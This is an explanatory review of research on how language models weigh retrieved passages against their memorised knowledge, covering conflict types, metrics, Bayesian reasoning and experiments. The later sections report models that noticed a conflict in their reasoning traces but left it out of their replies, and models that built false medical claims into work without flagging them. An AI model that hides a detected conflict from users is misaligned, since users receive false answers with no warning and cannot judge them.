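# How Language Models Resolve Conflicting Factual Evidence

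## Three kinds of factual conflict and how a preference is measured

A knowledge conflict occurs when the information available to a language model supports incompatible answers to the same factual question. A web page in the prompt may name one chief executive while the model's training text named another. Two web pages may contradict each other, or the training text may itself be inconsistent. Since about 2021, researchers have run experiments to find out which answer models give and what influences it.

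*Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of the field, cites a finding that Google returns conflicting evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions. A chatbot that answers from search results will therefore encounter such conflicts often.

### Where a model's answers come from

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numerical strengths of the connections in its network) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of training examples in the billions or trillions. After pretraining, developers fine-tune the resulting base model, which means training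 it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples.

Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching its training text, whether or not that text is true. If most texts continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the model must favour "Paris" to predict well, and it learns a fact by doing so. If half the texts on another subject repeat a myth, the model must give the myth about half the probability to predict well.

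Parametric memory is what a model can recall without a document, and it is named after the model's weights, which are also called parameters. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gives a small demonstration. In a task about Hemingway, BART, a 400-million-parameter model, was given the opening words "The Sun" and completed the title *The Sun Also Rises* with no source text to copy from.

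This memory stops changing when training stops. Liu and Roth give the example of Amazon Web Services. Matt Garman became its head in June 2024, but a model trained on older text may still answer "Andy Jassy" when asked who runs it.

Retrieval-augmented generation, which Lewis and colleagues introduced, gets around this by fetching documents when a question is asked. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word chunks and stored a numerical vector for each. A retriever turned the question into a vector and picked the handful of chunks that matched it best. The generator, again BART, then took the question and those chunks as input and produced an answer. An operator could update the system's facts by replacing the document collection, without changing the generator. Current chatbots with web access use the same general idea, though the implementations differ.

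A language model that retrieves documents still uses what it learned in training. On Natural Questions, a standard set of real Google queries, Lewis and colleagues' system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved document contained the right answer. A program that could only copy from the documents would have scored zero. Each answer therefore draws on two sources, the weights and the context (all the text in the prompt, including anything the user has asserted), and these can disagree.

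### One question, three conflicts

The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual classification, which sorts conflicts by where the conflicting information is located. Its example is the question of which team has won the most football World Cups, to which the correct answer is Brazil, with five.

**Context-memory conflict** is a disagreement between the prompt and the model's parametric memory. For example, a model might answer "Brazil" when given no document, then receive a passage that calls Italy the most successful side, with four titles. Xu and colleagues name two causes, which call for opposite responses. The passage is right if the world has changed since training, as at Amazon Web Services, but the memory is right if the passage is misinformation. Often the prompt contains nothing to show which has happened.

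**Inter-context conflict** is a disagreement between passages in the same prompt, such as when one retrieved page ranks Italy first and another ranks Brazil first. Misinformation can cause this, and so can a search that returns both an old page and its correction. If the model also has its own answer, at least one of the passages must contradict it, so inter-context conflict normally occurs together with context-memory conflict. An experimenter studying how a model weighs two documents therefore has to track which one, if either, matches the model's own answer.

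**Intra-memory conflict** occurs when a model's weights hold incompatible answers to the same question, so that even without any documents its answer changes depending on how the question is worded. For example, a model might answer "Brazil" when asked which team has won the most World Cups, but "Germany" when asked to name the most successful nation in the tournament's history. Xu and colleagues trace this mainly to inconsistent training data. They also cite knowledge editing, where engineers alter the weights to change a single fact and the change fails to carry over to other phrasings, and the randomness in how models produce text. This last cause seems to merit some caution, because a model that picks its words partly at random can give two answers to the same prompt, so one pair of differing replies is weak evidence of two stored facts.

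Researchers have studied some of the three kinds of conflict much more than others. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) lists many studies of context-memory conflict but only two notable earlier studies of intra-memory conflict, one of which found that models are more uncertain about disputable facts than about settled ones. Researchers still use the classification. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to software agents whose stored notes contradict their written procedures, and classifies this as inter-context conflict because both texts reach the model through the prompt.

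### Building a test

To measure a model's preference between memory and context, an experimenter first has to find out what the memory contains. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets out a clear, step-by-step procedure.

The experimenters first ask the model a question without giving it any documents, for example "Who is the chief scientist of Google DeepMind?" The model gives its memory answer, "Demis Hassabis", and writes some supporting background. The experimenters then choose a different answer of the same type, such as "Jeff Dean", as the counter-answer and have ChatGPT write a passage of evidence for it. Finally, they add this passage to the prompt and ask the question again. The model must choose between the memory answer, the counter-answer and "Uncertain", because a free-form reply might mention both names without making clear which one it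 endorsed.

Xie and colleagues apply several filters before that last step. They drop any question to which the model initially replied "Unknown", which for ChatGPT was 11% of PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places and works. A second program checks that each passage supports its answer; it was right on 99% of 200 examples that the researchers checked by hand. The researchers also repeat each question while showing the model its own background text as evidence. If the answer changes, they drop the question because the model's memory was not firm enough to test. The answer changed for 2.3% of PopQA questions with Llama2-70B and 16.6% with Vicuna-33B, both open models from 2023.

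The test keeps a model's wrong answers, on the grounds that a false memory is still a memory. This includes the 48.7% of PopQA questions that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered incorrectly. In one case, a model named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*. The counter-answer was the true producer, Otto Preminger, so a model that switched to the passage's answer would be correct. A test of this design measures whether a model follows its memory or the passage, not whether its answer is accurate.

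The standard summary number is the memorization ratio, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced:

memorization ratio = memory answers ÷ (memory answers + counter-answers)

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and gives 60 memory answers, 30 counter-answers and 10 replies of "uncertain". The ratio is 60/90, or 67%, because it excludes the uncertain replies. This can mislead. A model with 6 memory answers, 3 counter-answers and 91 uncertain replies also scores 67%, though it behaves very differently. Longpre and colleagues therefore also report a category called "other" for replies that match neither answer, which was often large in their experiments.

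The definition of memory also varies between papers. Xie and colleagues used the answer the model gives with no document. Longpre and colleagues took questions the model had answered correctly from the original passage, altered the passage, and counted how often the original answer persisted. This is one of several reasons that comparisons across papers need care. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) used the same ratio as Longpre and colleagues but reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which source models favor.

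### The answer written and the probability behind it

Even when the answers are counted carefully, the ratio reflects only what the model writes. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities can change a lot without changing the written answer.

Suppose a model gives its memory answer a probability of 90% and the counter-answer 10%. After it reads a contrary passage, the probabilities are 55% and 45%. If the model always outputs the more likely answer, its reply stays the same, and the passage counts as a failure under the memorization ratio. If the probabilities had shifted a little further, to 45% and 55%, the passage would have counted as a complete success.

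Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed a measure that picks up the movement itself. Their persuasion score compares the probabilities of all the answers with and without the passage:

persuasion score = Σ p(answer | passage, question) × ln [ p(answer | passage, question) ÷ p(answer | question) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers and is measured in nats, the equivalent of bits for natural logarithms. A passage that changes nothing scores 0. The shift from 90/10 to 55/45 scores about 0.41, and the shift to 45/55 about 0.63, so two cases that the memorization ratio puts at opposite extremes have fairly close scores. Du and colleagues call the average score over many passages the susceptibility of a question about a given person or thing. It measures how far context in general can move the answer.

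The score ignores direction, so a passage that raises the probability of the memory answer from 55% to 90% also counts as "persuasive". Du and colleagues looked only at the probabilities of the first token, because a full answer can take countless forms. When they checked the score against the written answers of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the two agreed only in part. Passages that matched the written answer had significantly higher scores than passages that did not for 59% of open-ended query types and 34% of yes-or-no query types.

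Longpre and colleagues had already found signs that an altered passage can affect a model without changing its answer. On training-set questions where their model kept its original answer despite the altered passage, it was less confident than with the unaltered passage in 63% of cases. Chance alone would give about half, so the effect is modest, but the altered passage probably did lower the model's confidence in some of those answers.

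### What an ideal reasoner would do

All this describes what models do without giving a standard for judging it. Longpre and colleagues assume that a model should ideally prefer the answer in the passage. That standard is reasonable for a reading system whose operators want to update its facts by changing its documents. It is much less suitable for finding the truth, because whoever wrote the passage determines the answer. Xu and colleagues conclude that there is no definitive rule for whether context should rank above memory or below it.

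Probability theory provides a standard if we can put numbers on the evidence. The calculation is simplest in odds. If only two answers are possible and the first is four times as probable as the second, the odds are 4:1, so the first has a probability of 4/5, or 80%. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the first answer is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true.

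odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of each independent piece

Suppose an ideal reasoner starts with odds of 4:1 in favour of the memory answer, and each independent passage multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 3.

| Passages in the prompt | Odds for the memory answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4:1 | 80% |
| One for, one against | 4 × 3 ÷ 3 = 4:1 | 80% |
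| One for, two independent ones against | 4 × 3 ÷ 3 ÷ 3 = 4:3 | 57% |
| One for, one against, and a copy of the one against | 4:1 | 80% |

With one passage on each side, the evidence cancels and the reasoner is back at 80% confidence in the memory answer. Keeping that answer follows from the arithmetic, though an observer who saw only the reply might easily mistake it for stubbornness. Even two independent passages against the answer and one for it do not overturn it, although the reasoner should then be much less sure.

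By the same arithmetic, no single memorization ratio is correct for every test. In the simplest test, with one contrary passage and no supporting one, an ideal reasoner who starts at 4:1 in favor of the memory answer ends at 4:3 and keeps it. One who starts at 2:1 ends at 2:3, which gives the memory answer a 40% probability, and switches. The ideal ratio would be 100% over a set of questions of the first kind and 0% over a set of the second. Keeping a prior answer is therefore an error only when the prior was weaker than the evidence against it, and a researcher needs to know the strength of both to tell.

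A second passage that merely copies the first would appear whether or not the claim were true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. A reasoner who mistakes the copy for a new source falls from 80% to 57% on no new information. Mistaking two copies for new sources lowers the figure to 31%, which reverses the answer. Counting copies as new sources is an error whatever the starting odds were.

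Professions that weigh testimony have rules against counting repeated reports as separate evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points to the newsroom's two-source rule, under which journalists count independent sources rather than the outlets that ran the story. According to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), people who pool clinical evidence count each study once, however many papers report on it.

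Real documents are seldom exact copies or fully independent. A newspaper may reprint an agency story after one phone call to check it, and that call adds some evidence. If it gave the second contrary passage a factor of 1.5 instead of 3, the probability of the memory answer would be 73%. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) tests models on such intermediate cases, with four levels of dependence and an exact correct probability for each. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that sources can be dependent because they draw on the same material. Three AI agents that search the same collection of documents, for example, may supply much less evidence than three independent sources. A word-for-word duplicate published without any checking adds no evidence, but outside a laboratory the right discount for a partly dependent source is usually a guess.

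## Swapped names, coherent passages and what makes a text convincing

The simplest conflict to test is a prompt that contradicts the model's memory and contains no evidence for the remembered answer. Early experiments with such prompts gave results that were hard to reconcile. In 2021 models often kept their remembered answers, in 2022 they almost never did, and in 2023 the same chatbots kept or abandoned them depending on how the researchers had created the contradicting passage.

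### Changing one name

Longpre and colleagues made their contradicting passages by find-and-replace. Their program located the answer to a question (a person, date, number, organisation or place) in a passage and replaced every mention of it with another answer of the same type from the same dataset, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. A sentence about the United States declaring war on Germany in April 1917 became one about declaring war on Taiwan.

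The researchers fine-tuned T5, which writes its answers as free text, to answer questions with one retrieved passage in the prompt, then tested it on altered passages. The version trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the swapped-in answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories, did so in up to 75%. The remaining replies matched neither answer.

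Most of this memorization involved answers that had appeared in the training set. In one run, the memorization ratio was 27.1% on new questions with such answers, but only 1.5% on new questions with unseen answers. For answers seen in training, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% in the 60-million-parameter version of T5 to at least 50% in the 11-billion-parameter version.

The quality of the training passages also had a large effect. When the researchers fine-tuned T5 on lower-ranked search results, which contained the answer less often, it ignored altered passages more often. Fine-tuning on passages that always contained the answer largely removed this behavior. This makes sense because a model that is often trained on passages without the answer will score better if it answers from memory.

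The habit was also easy to train away. Longpre and colleagues enlarged the training data by about a quarter with altered passages, marking the swapped-in answers as correct. The ratio on familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. The model also became about seven percentage points more accurate on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers.

### Training on a hundred passages

Fine-tuning probably explains most of the apparent reversal a year later. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* tested Fusion-in-Decoder, a system that is also built on T5 but takes in up to 100 retrieved passages at once. When the answer was swapped in every passage that mentioned it, the memorization ratio was 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. When the same kind of system was trained and tested on one passage at a time, the ratios were 14.1% and 34.8%.

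At least one of the 100 passages contained the right answer for almost 90% of the Natural Questions items, compared with just under half for a single passage. Training on 100 passages therefore rewarded the system for finding the answer in the text. It kept doing so when the researchers then showed it only one altered passage, and the ratio on Natural Questions was 1.5%. The effect was weaker on TriviaQA, where the ratio was 13.3%. These comparisons are somewhat rough because the researchers tested each version only on questions it had originally answered correctly, so the sets of questions differed.

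The system could have a low ratio without reading carefully. In another test, the researchers edited the verb and left the answer in place. "The 1995 Bills won the AFC East", a sentence about an American football team, became "the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East", so the passage no longer supported 1995 as an answer. Even when the edits covered every sentence that contained the answer, the system gave the original answer 71% of the time after a negation and 87% after a change to the future tense. It seems to have picked out a name or date of the right type from a relevant passage, with little regard for the meaning of the sentence.

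The researchers expected their result not to hold for models that had memorized much more information. The chatbots of 2023 were such models, and their developers had not fine-tuned them specifically to copy answers from retrieved passages.

### Writing the whole passage

Xie and colleagues tested three commercial models (ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2) and five open ones (Qwen-7B, two sizes of Llama2 and two sizes of Vicuna). They first repeated the name swap, this time on background text that the models themselves had produced. In one case the altered evidence read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." When the researchers asked for the capital of the USA, ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C."

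A person reading that sentence might well take the single word "London" for an editing mistake, because the monument and the country both still point to Washington. The three commercial models were especially likely to keep their memory answers in this test, and the larger versions of Llama2 and Vicuna kept them more often than the smaller ones.

The researchers then had ChatGPT write entire passages, using the procedure that produced the Jeff Dean example. They started with 14,267 questions from PopQA and 2,290 from StrategyQA. The PopQA questions come from Wikidata, an open database of facts. The StrategyQA questions are true-or-false and take several steps of reasoning, such as whether an NBA game could be completed within the span of the Six-Day War.

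If the model had answered a PopQA question correctly, they chose as the counter-answer another entity that fitted the same relation, such as a different capital city. If it had answered wrongly, they used the correct answer. For StrategyQA, they reversed the model's answer. They used a template to turn each PopQA counter-answer into a one-sentence claim, then told ChatGPT to write realistic evidence for the claim and allowed it to make things up.

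To support the false claim that Néma was the capital of the Kingdom of France, ChatGPT cited the official government website and said the royal palace was in Néma. It also credited *Orlando finto pazzo*, a Vivaldi opera, to the video-game composer Yasunori Mitsuda, and invented an interview with him and a 2019 premiere in Milan. In a pilot with 1,000 examples, GPT-4's passages were about as persuasive as ChatGPT's, so the researchers used ChatGPT, which was cheaper.

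The checks on memory and evidence removed many questions, leaving 9,544 PopQA questions for GPT-4 and only 3,787 for Vicuna-33B. The last check, which dropped any counter-passage that failed to support its answer, removed about 17% of the questions that had passed the earlier checks for GPT-4 and about half for Vicuna-33B. Each model was therefore tested on a different set of questions, all with passages that clearly supported the counter-answer.

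All eight models were highly receptive to the generated passage when it was the only evidence. The clearest numbers come from a run with two passages, both supporting the counter-answer. Some of these passages probably came from Wikipedia, because the run also used human-written text.

| Model | Ratio on PopQA | Ratio on StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 13.0% |
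| PaLM2 | 15.8% | 18.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| Llama2-7B | 2.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0% | 11.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7% | 44.9% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 32.1% |

On PopQA, the models gave up their memory answers in the great majority of cases. Results varied more on StrategyQA. Vicuna-7B had the lowest ratio on PopQA and the highest on StrategyQA, although ChatGPT had written the generated passages for both datasets. One possible reason is that a passage about selfie deaths bears only indirectly on whether selfies are more dangerous than plague, while a passage about a film's producer states the answer. PaLM2 also chose "Uncertain" for 22.6% of the StrategyQA questions in this test, and the ratio excludes those responses.

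Xie and colleagues read 50 of the cases in which a model kept its answer from memory despite a generated passage that contradicted it. They attributed 34 of them to problems with the questions or passages. Some passages contradicted common sense, such as one arguing that snow is black. In other cases the question gave the answer away, as when it named EuroBasket 1953 and the passage described that as a cycling event. A few cases were ambiguous, such as a passage that called *The Fly* a romance film, which is partly true.

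### How much of this was coherence?

Xie and colleagues concluded that models readily accept contrary evidence if it is coherent, and that earlier researchers had found models stubborn because their passages were incoherent. The London example makes this plausible, and so do the results on model size. Larger models clung to their memories more when the researchers had only swapped a name. With two coherent passages, the gap on PopQA was small, at 3.0% against 2.6% for the two Llama2 models and 4.6% against 1.7% for the two Vicuna models. If larger models held on to their memories more tightly whatever the passage, the gap should have been bigger here too, but the questions also differed, so this is only suggestive.

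It is less clear that incoherence explains the 2021 results. Longpre and colleagues had people grade between 80 and 100 examples of each kind of passage. The graders found the swapped-in name grammatical in 84% of cases, compared with 98% for the original text. They marked the expected answer to the question in 82% of the altered passages and 91% of the originals. Grammatical text can still be incoherent, as the London sentence shows, but people could usually tell which answer the altered passages gave.

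The system trained on 100 passages gives a stronger reason for doubt. When the researchers swapped the name in every passage on Natural Questions, the system gave the original answer in only 2.4% of cases and the swapped-in answer in 64.5%. Its other replies matched neither. T5 also largely stopped answering from memory once its training data included altered passages. Incoherence alone therefore did not make a model answer from memory. It may still have made the 2023 chatbots, which had no such training, less likely to rely on the passage.

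Even in the 2023 experiment, the two kinds of passage differed in more than coherence. ChatGPT was asked to support the counter-answer, so its passages often open by stating it and may also cite an official website or a study. Swapping a name in existing background text adds no new argument for the new name.

The swapped and generated passages also seem to have been tested on different questions. Xie and colleagues describe the swap as replacing the true answer wherever it appeared in the model's background text. If so, it could only have worked for questions the model remembered correctly, and the altered passage always supported a false answer. The generated set also included questions the model had answered wrongly, where the passage supported the true answer. For GPT-4, nearly half of the PopQA questions were in that group before filtering. A model may well give up a mistaken memory more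 easily than a correct one, which would have made the generated passages look more persuasive than they were.

A cleaner test would change only the coherence. An experimenter could replace the Washington Monument with Big Ben in the London passage, so that every clue agreed, and keep the length and sentence structure the same. If models then switched to London, it would be hard to attribute the switch to anything but coherence.

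### Following a passage without believing it

A model might also give the passage's answer because it treats answering from the passage as the task. A pupil who reads in a test passage that London is the capital of the USA will probably answer "London" while still believing that the capital is Washington.

Xie and colleagues say their instruction guides the models to answer from the evidence, but the prompts they list are a little less strict. When every passage supported the same answer, the prompt asked the model to choose an answer according to the given information "and your knowledge". A model that kept its memory answer was therefore also following instructions, which weakens the objection somewhat. But the prompt put the given information first, and only one of the options had a passage supporting it.

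If the models received the same instruction with both kinds of passage, something about the passages themselves must have affected whether the models accepted them. Obedience to the instruction could explain why the models accepted generated passages so often, but it doesn't explain well why they rejected passages with swapped names.

The researchers took 1,000 cases in which Llama2-7B had accepted the counter-answer from a lone passage. In 91.3% of them, the model had given that answer a probability of at least 95%. Such high probabilities could mean that the passage convinced the model, or that the model was confident about which option the examiner wanted.

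Newer evidence suggests that some of this acceptance is silent compliance. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2026 on Xie and colleagues' PopQA passages and on passages from two other sources. It used only questions that all five models reliably answered correctly from memory, so a model that followed the passage was always wrong. This makes it a useful check on the 2023 result, because it excludes questions where the passage was correcting a model's mistake. Across the five models, most answers on PopQA still followed the passage.

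Each model had to write a short justification before its answer, but only about a third of the justifications across all the datasets mentioned the conflict. Three of the models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro) flagged it substantially more often in their reasoning traces, the text a model produces before its reply. So in at least some cases, a model identified the conflict but left it out of its reply. But in most cases where a model followed the passage, Luo and colleagues found no sign that it had detected a conflict.

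Whether the model believed a false answer makes little difference to a user who receives it with no warning, but it matters more to anyone who wants to use these tests to work out what a model believes.

### Relevance, wording and format

If coherence only partly explains why a model finds a passage convincing, other features must also matter. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) looks for these features in real web pages about controversial questions. The researchers gave a model a yes-or-no question and two paragraphs, one supporting each side, and recorded which paragraph the answer agreed with. They ran every pair in both orders because models often favour a passage for its position. A paragraph's win rate is the proportion of its comparisons in which the model's answer agreed with it.

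This is a two-sided test, so the model's own opinion can affect the outcome. If a model already leans towards "yes", every "yes" paragraph is more likely to win. Comparing paragraphs that support the same side of the same question removes most of this effect, because they all have the same advantage, and any remaining difference in win rate should come from the text.

According to Liu and Roth, relevance to the question mattered most. The models often disregarded style, such as whether a paragraph cited scientific references or kept a neutral tone. This offers another explanation for the 2023 result. A passage that ChatGPT wrote to support "Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France" answers the question in almost the same words, so a model that favours relevant text would prefer it whether or not it was coherent.

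It is reasonable to require evidence to be relevant, since a paragraph with no bearing on the question has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's belief. But when two paragraphs both address the question, a closer match in wording is very little evidence of which one is true. Anyone who wants to mislead a model can write a page that directly answers the question they expect it to be asked.

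People who face conflicting pages report using different cues. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, had annotators compare conflicting Google results and explain why they chose one answer over another. The most common reason was that most pages agreed on the answer. Annotators also cited trustworthy sources and their own common sense, and fewer cited the publication date. The interface showed each page's web domain, which may have encouraged them to think about sources. The four reported reasons do not include relevance or wording, but annotators may have responded to those as well without saying so.

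Asking a model for its reasons is even less informative. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* reports that when models were asked directly whether a paragraph was persuasive, their replies had little correlation with the win rates. To find out what sways a model, an experimenter has to vary the text and see how the answers change.

Luo and colleagues did this for format. They took questions in health, psychology and economics from MMLU-Pro, a test of advanced subject knowledge, and chose the most believable wrong answer to each. A language model wrote an argument for the wrong answer, then rewrote it as a casual post, an encyclopedia-style article and a formal research paper. Of the 150 questions they sampled, 86 passed their checks, one of which required every model to answer correctly at least 80% of the time without the document.

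One question concerns a man with a stab wound to the chest. The correct treatment is to drain fluid from around the heart, but the false documents recommend draining the space around the lungs. The casual version is a 120-word LinkedIn post by an invented trauma surgeon, with 428 reactions. The encyclopedia version is 581 words long and cites a standard trauma manual. The researchers asked each model to use the document in a piece of work, such as a student's notes or an emergency department's protocol.

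Format had little effect on four of the five models, which went along with nearly all requests in every format, though slightly less often for the encyclopedia version. Claude Sonnet 5, however, became less willing as the document became more formal, the opposite of what we would expect if it simply deferred to scholarly presentation. Luo and colleagues suggest that the longer documents gave it more false detail to object to. Since length and detail increased along with formality, the experiment cannot separate their effects. It is worrying that, across the models, replies to more formal documents less often made clear which claims came from the document.

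The document's claim mattered more. In the 2021 experiments, Longpre and colleagues had already found that, on questions with familiar answers, T5 was more likely to switch to the new answer if it was a famous person rather than an obscure one. They also tried replacing answers with ones of the wrong type. When they replaced a date or number with a name, T5 still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar material. It followed the altered text more often when the original answer was itself a name.

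Luo and colleagues had the five models rate the encyclopedia-style documents for plausibility on a scale from 0 (scientifically impossible) to 3 (already established). As the rating rose, the proportion of replies that flagged a conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter. The researchers also tried rating the documents for internal coherence and for how expert they sounded, but almost every document scored at the top on both. Coherence therefore cannot explain why models objected to some documents far more than others.

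The plausibility result is partly circular, however. The top rating means that a document agrees with established knowledge, so a model that rates a false document highly has already failed to recognise the error and would be unlikely to flag it later. Even so, a model sometimes rated a document as fully plausible when asked directly, then raised a conflict with it when asked to use it.

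## The model's own answer and well-known facts

When the prompt contains only one passage and it contradicts the model's own answer, nothing in the prompt supports that answer. But a search engine usually returns several pages, and some of them may agree with the model. In 2023 Xie and colleagues tested this case by showing the model two passages in random order and asking it to choose an answer again. One was the background text the model had written for its answer from memory, and the other was ChatGPT's contrary passage.

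### One passage on each side

A single supporting passage made a large difference. The table gives the memorization ratios on PopQA.

| Passages in the prompt | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Two against the memory answer | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| One for, two against | 50.3% | 30.0% |
| One for, one against | 65.4% | 43.0% |
| Two for, two against | 75.4% | 63.3% |
| Two for, one against | 91.0% | 86.2% |

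Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias, meaning that models prefer evidence that agrees with their memory. But anyone who responds to evidence will keep an answer more often when something supports it. The reasoner from the earlier odds table starts at 4:1, then multiplies the odds by 3 for each independent supporting passage and divides them by 3 for each contrary one. Two contrary passages make the reasoner switch answers, and adding one supporting passage makes it switch back. GPT-4's jump from 8.9% to 50.3% is therefore compatible with having no bias.

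The results with one passage on each side fit the label less well, because they don't show that the models relied too much on memory. ChatGPT, at 43%, and Vicuna-7B, at 45.9%, chose the passage that contradicted their memory more often than the one that agreed with it. The other six models ranged from 51.7% to GPT-4's 65.4%. If the two passages are equally strong, they cancel out, and an ideal reasoner would always keep the answer it already thought more likely. By that standard, even GPT-4 abandoned its remembered answer too often. The contrary passages may have been stronger, since ChatGPT wrote them to argue for a particular answer, and in that case some switching would be right.

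Xie and colleagues have better evidence from a smaller test on ChatGPT, where they cut one of the two passages down to a bare answer. Cutting the contrary passage raised the share of memory answers from 42.7% to 79.9%, while cutting the supporting passage left it almost unchanged, at 43.9%. If ChatGPT preferred whichever answer had more text behind it, cutting the supporting passage should have lowered the share about as much as cutting the contrary passage raised it, so memory was clearly contributing something. Xie and colleagues see this unequal treatment as further evidence of confirmation bias, but they also point out that the model already has the supporting details in its weights, so it may not need a passage to repeat them.

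ChatGPT almost never kept its memory answer when every passage opposed it, but it kept that answer 44% of the time when the prompt also mentioned it without a supporting argument. That effect seems oddly large for a mere mention. ChatGPT may have interpreted the task as choosing among the answers that the documents mentioned. This explanation fits another test, in which the prompt contained only one irrelevant passage. ChatGPT gave its memory answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "Uncertain" 72% of the time, although nothing contradicted its memory. If it strongly favored its memory answers, it would surely have given them more often in this test.

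Balanced evidence should cancel out whatever the amount, so the rise from one passage each to two also needs explaining. Xie and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the bias grows as supporting evidence accumulates. However, the added passages were not matched pairs. The researchers used human-written text, mostly from Wikipedia, for the true answer and had ChatGPT write more text to even up the numbers. On StrategyQA, which uses true-or-false questions, the rise disappeared for GPT-4 (72.8% with one passage each, 72.9% with two) and ChatGPT (50.0% and 48.9%), but it persisted for some other models.

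The ratio excludes uncertain replies, which matters a good deal on StrategyQA. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT answered "Uncertain" to 33.7% of these questions and PaLM2 to 41.8%, which is a sensible response to evenly divided evidence. On PopQA, ChatGPT said it was uncertain only 0.6% of the time.

### Majorities and running order

In all these tests, the models tended to give the answer that more passages supported. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, found the same with LLaMA2 7B and call it majority rule. They varied the ratio of true to misleading passages from 2:0 through 2:2 to 0:2, in prompts of 5, 10 or 20 passages. Following the majority works well when the passages come from independent and roughly equally reliable sources, but poorly when they repeat each other.

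Newer models, like those tested in 2023, change their answers much more often when every document opposes them than when the documents are mixed. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with about nine real web pages each. Given all the pages for a question, four models agreed with the majority of them 68% to 73% of the time. They changed the answer they had given without the pages on only 10% to 22% of questions. In a smaller sample where every page opposed that answer, they changed it on 63% to 68% of questions. The questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the models were right to keep theirs.

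Passage order was a serious problem in 2023. On PopQA, Llama2-7B had a memorization ratio of 33.3% when the passage supporting its own answer came first and 82.8% when the contradicting passage came first, so it mostly followed the later passage. A model that always did so would score 0% in one order and 100% in the other, averaging 50%. Llama2-7B averaged 58%, so its apparent choice between memory and evidence mostly reflected passage order, with a slight tilt towards memory. PaLM2 also favoured the later passage (38.6% and 72.2%), while ChatGPT mildly favoured the earlier one (46.7% and 40.1%).

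GPT-4's ratio changed by less than two points. Its result with the order randomised was 61.9% in this experiment and 65.4% in the main one, so differences of a few points between Xie and colleagues' figures probably mean little. The effect of position also varied with the kind of question. On StrategyQA, Llama2-7B scored 84.0% in one order and 86.2% in the other.

Naphade found a smaller effect in newer models, which were less likely to change their answer when the document that agreed with them came first. For Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, the difference was 3.5%.

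### Facts that everyone knows

PopQA records monthly Wikipedia page views for each question's subject as a rough measure of fame. Xie and colleagues found that when models were given one passage supporting their memory answer and one contradicting it, they kept the memory answer more often as page views rose. GPT-4 kept about 80% of its answers to the most popular questions. Xie and colleagues suggest that these facts appeared more often in the training data, which made the models more confident in them.

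Jin and colleagues found a similar trend when all the passages contradicted the model's own answer. The models mostly followed the passages on questions about obscure subjects and relied more on memory for better-known ones. The researchers call this an availability bias, after the human tendency to judge something more likely because examples come easily to mind.

Ease of recall may be a fairly good guide to truth for a language model, despite what the name implies, since models generally recall facts about famous subjects more accurately. A contrary passage should therefore be less likely to change a model's answer about the capital of France than its answer about the producer of a forgotten film. To show a bias, an experimenter would have to compare famous and obscure facts that the model recalls with equal accuracy, and find that it still keeps its answer more often for the famous ones.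 Neither team made that comparison.

The slope persists in current models, though not uniformly. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 PopQA questions: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The contrary evidence was a single sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the film's director was Gus Trikonis). When the models saw only this sentence and the question, the subject's popularity made little difference for four of the five, which followed the sentence at least 94% of the time even for the most popular third of subjects. Llama 4 Maverick followed it 94.7% of the time for the least popular third but only 72.0% for the most popular.

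A subject's popularity affected how all five models responded once the conversation included their own earlier answer. Llama 4 Maverick then followed the sentence for 84.6% of the least popular subjects and 53.8% of the most popular. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the strength of a memory matters mainly when something has activated it.

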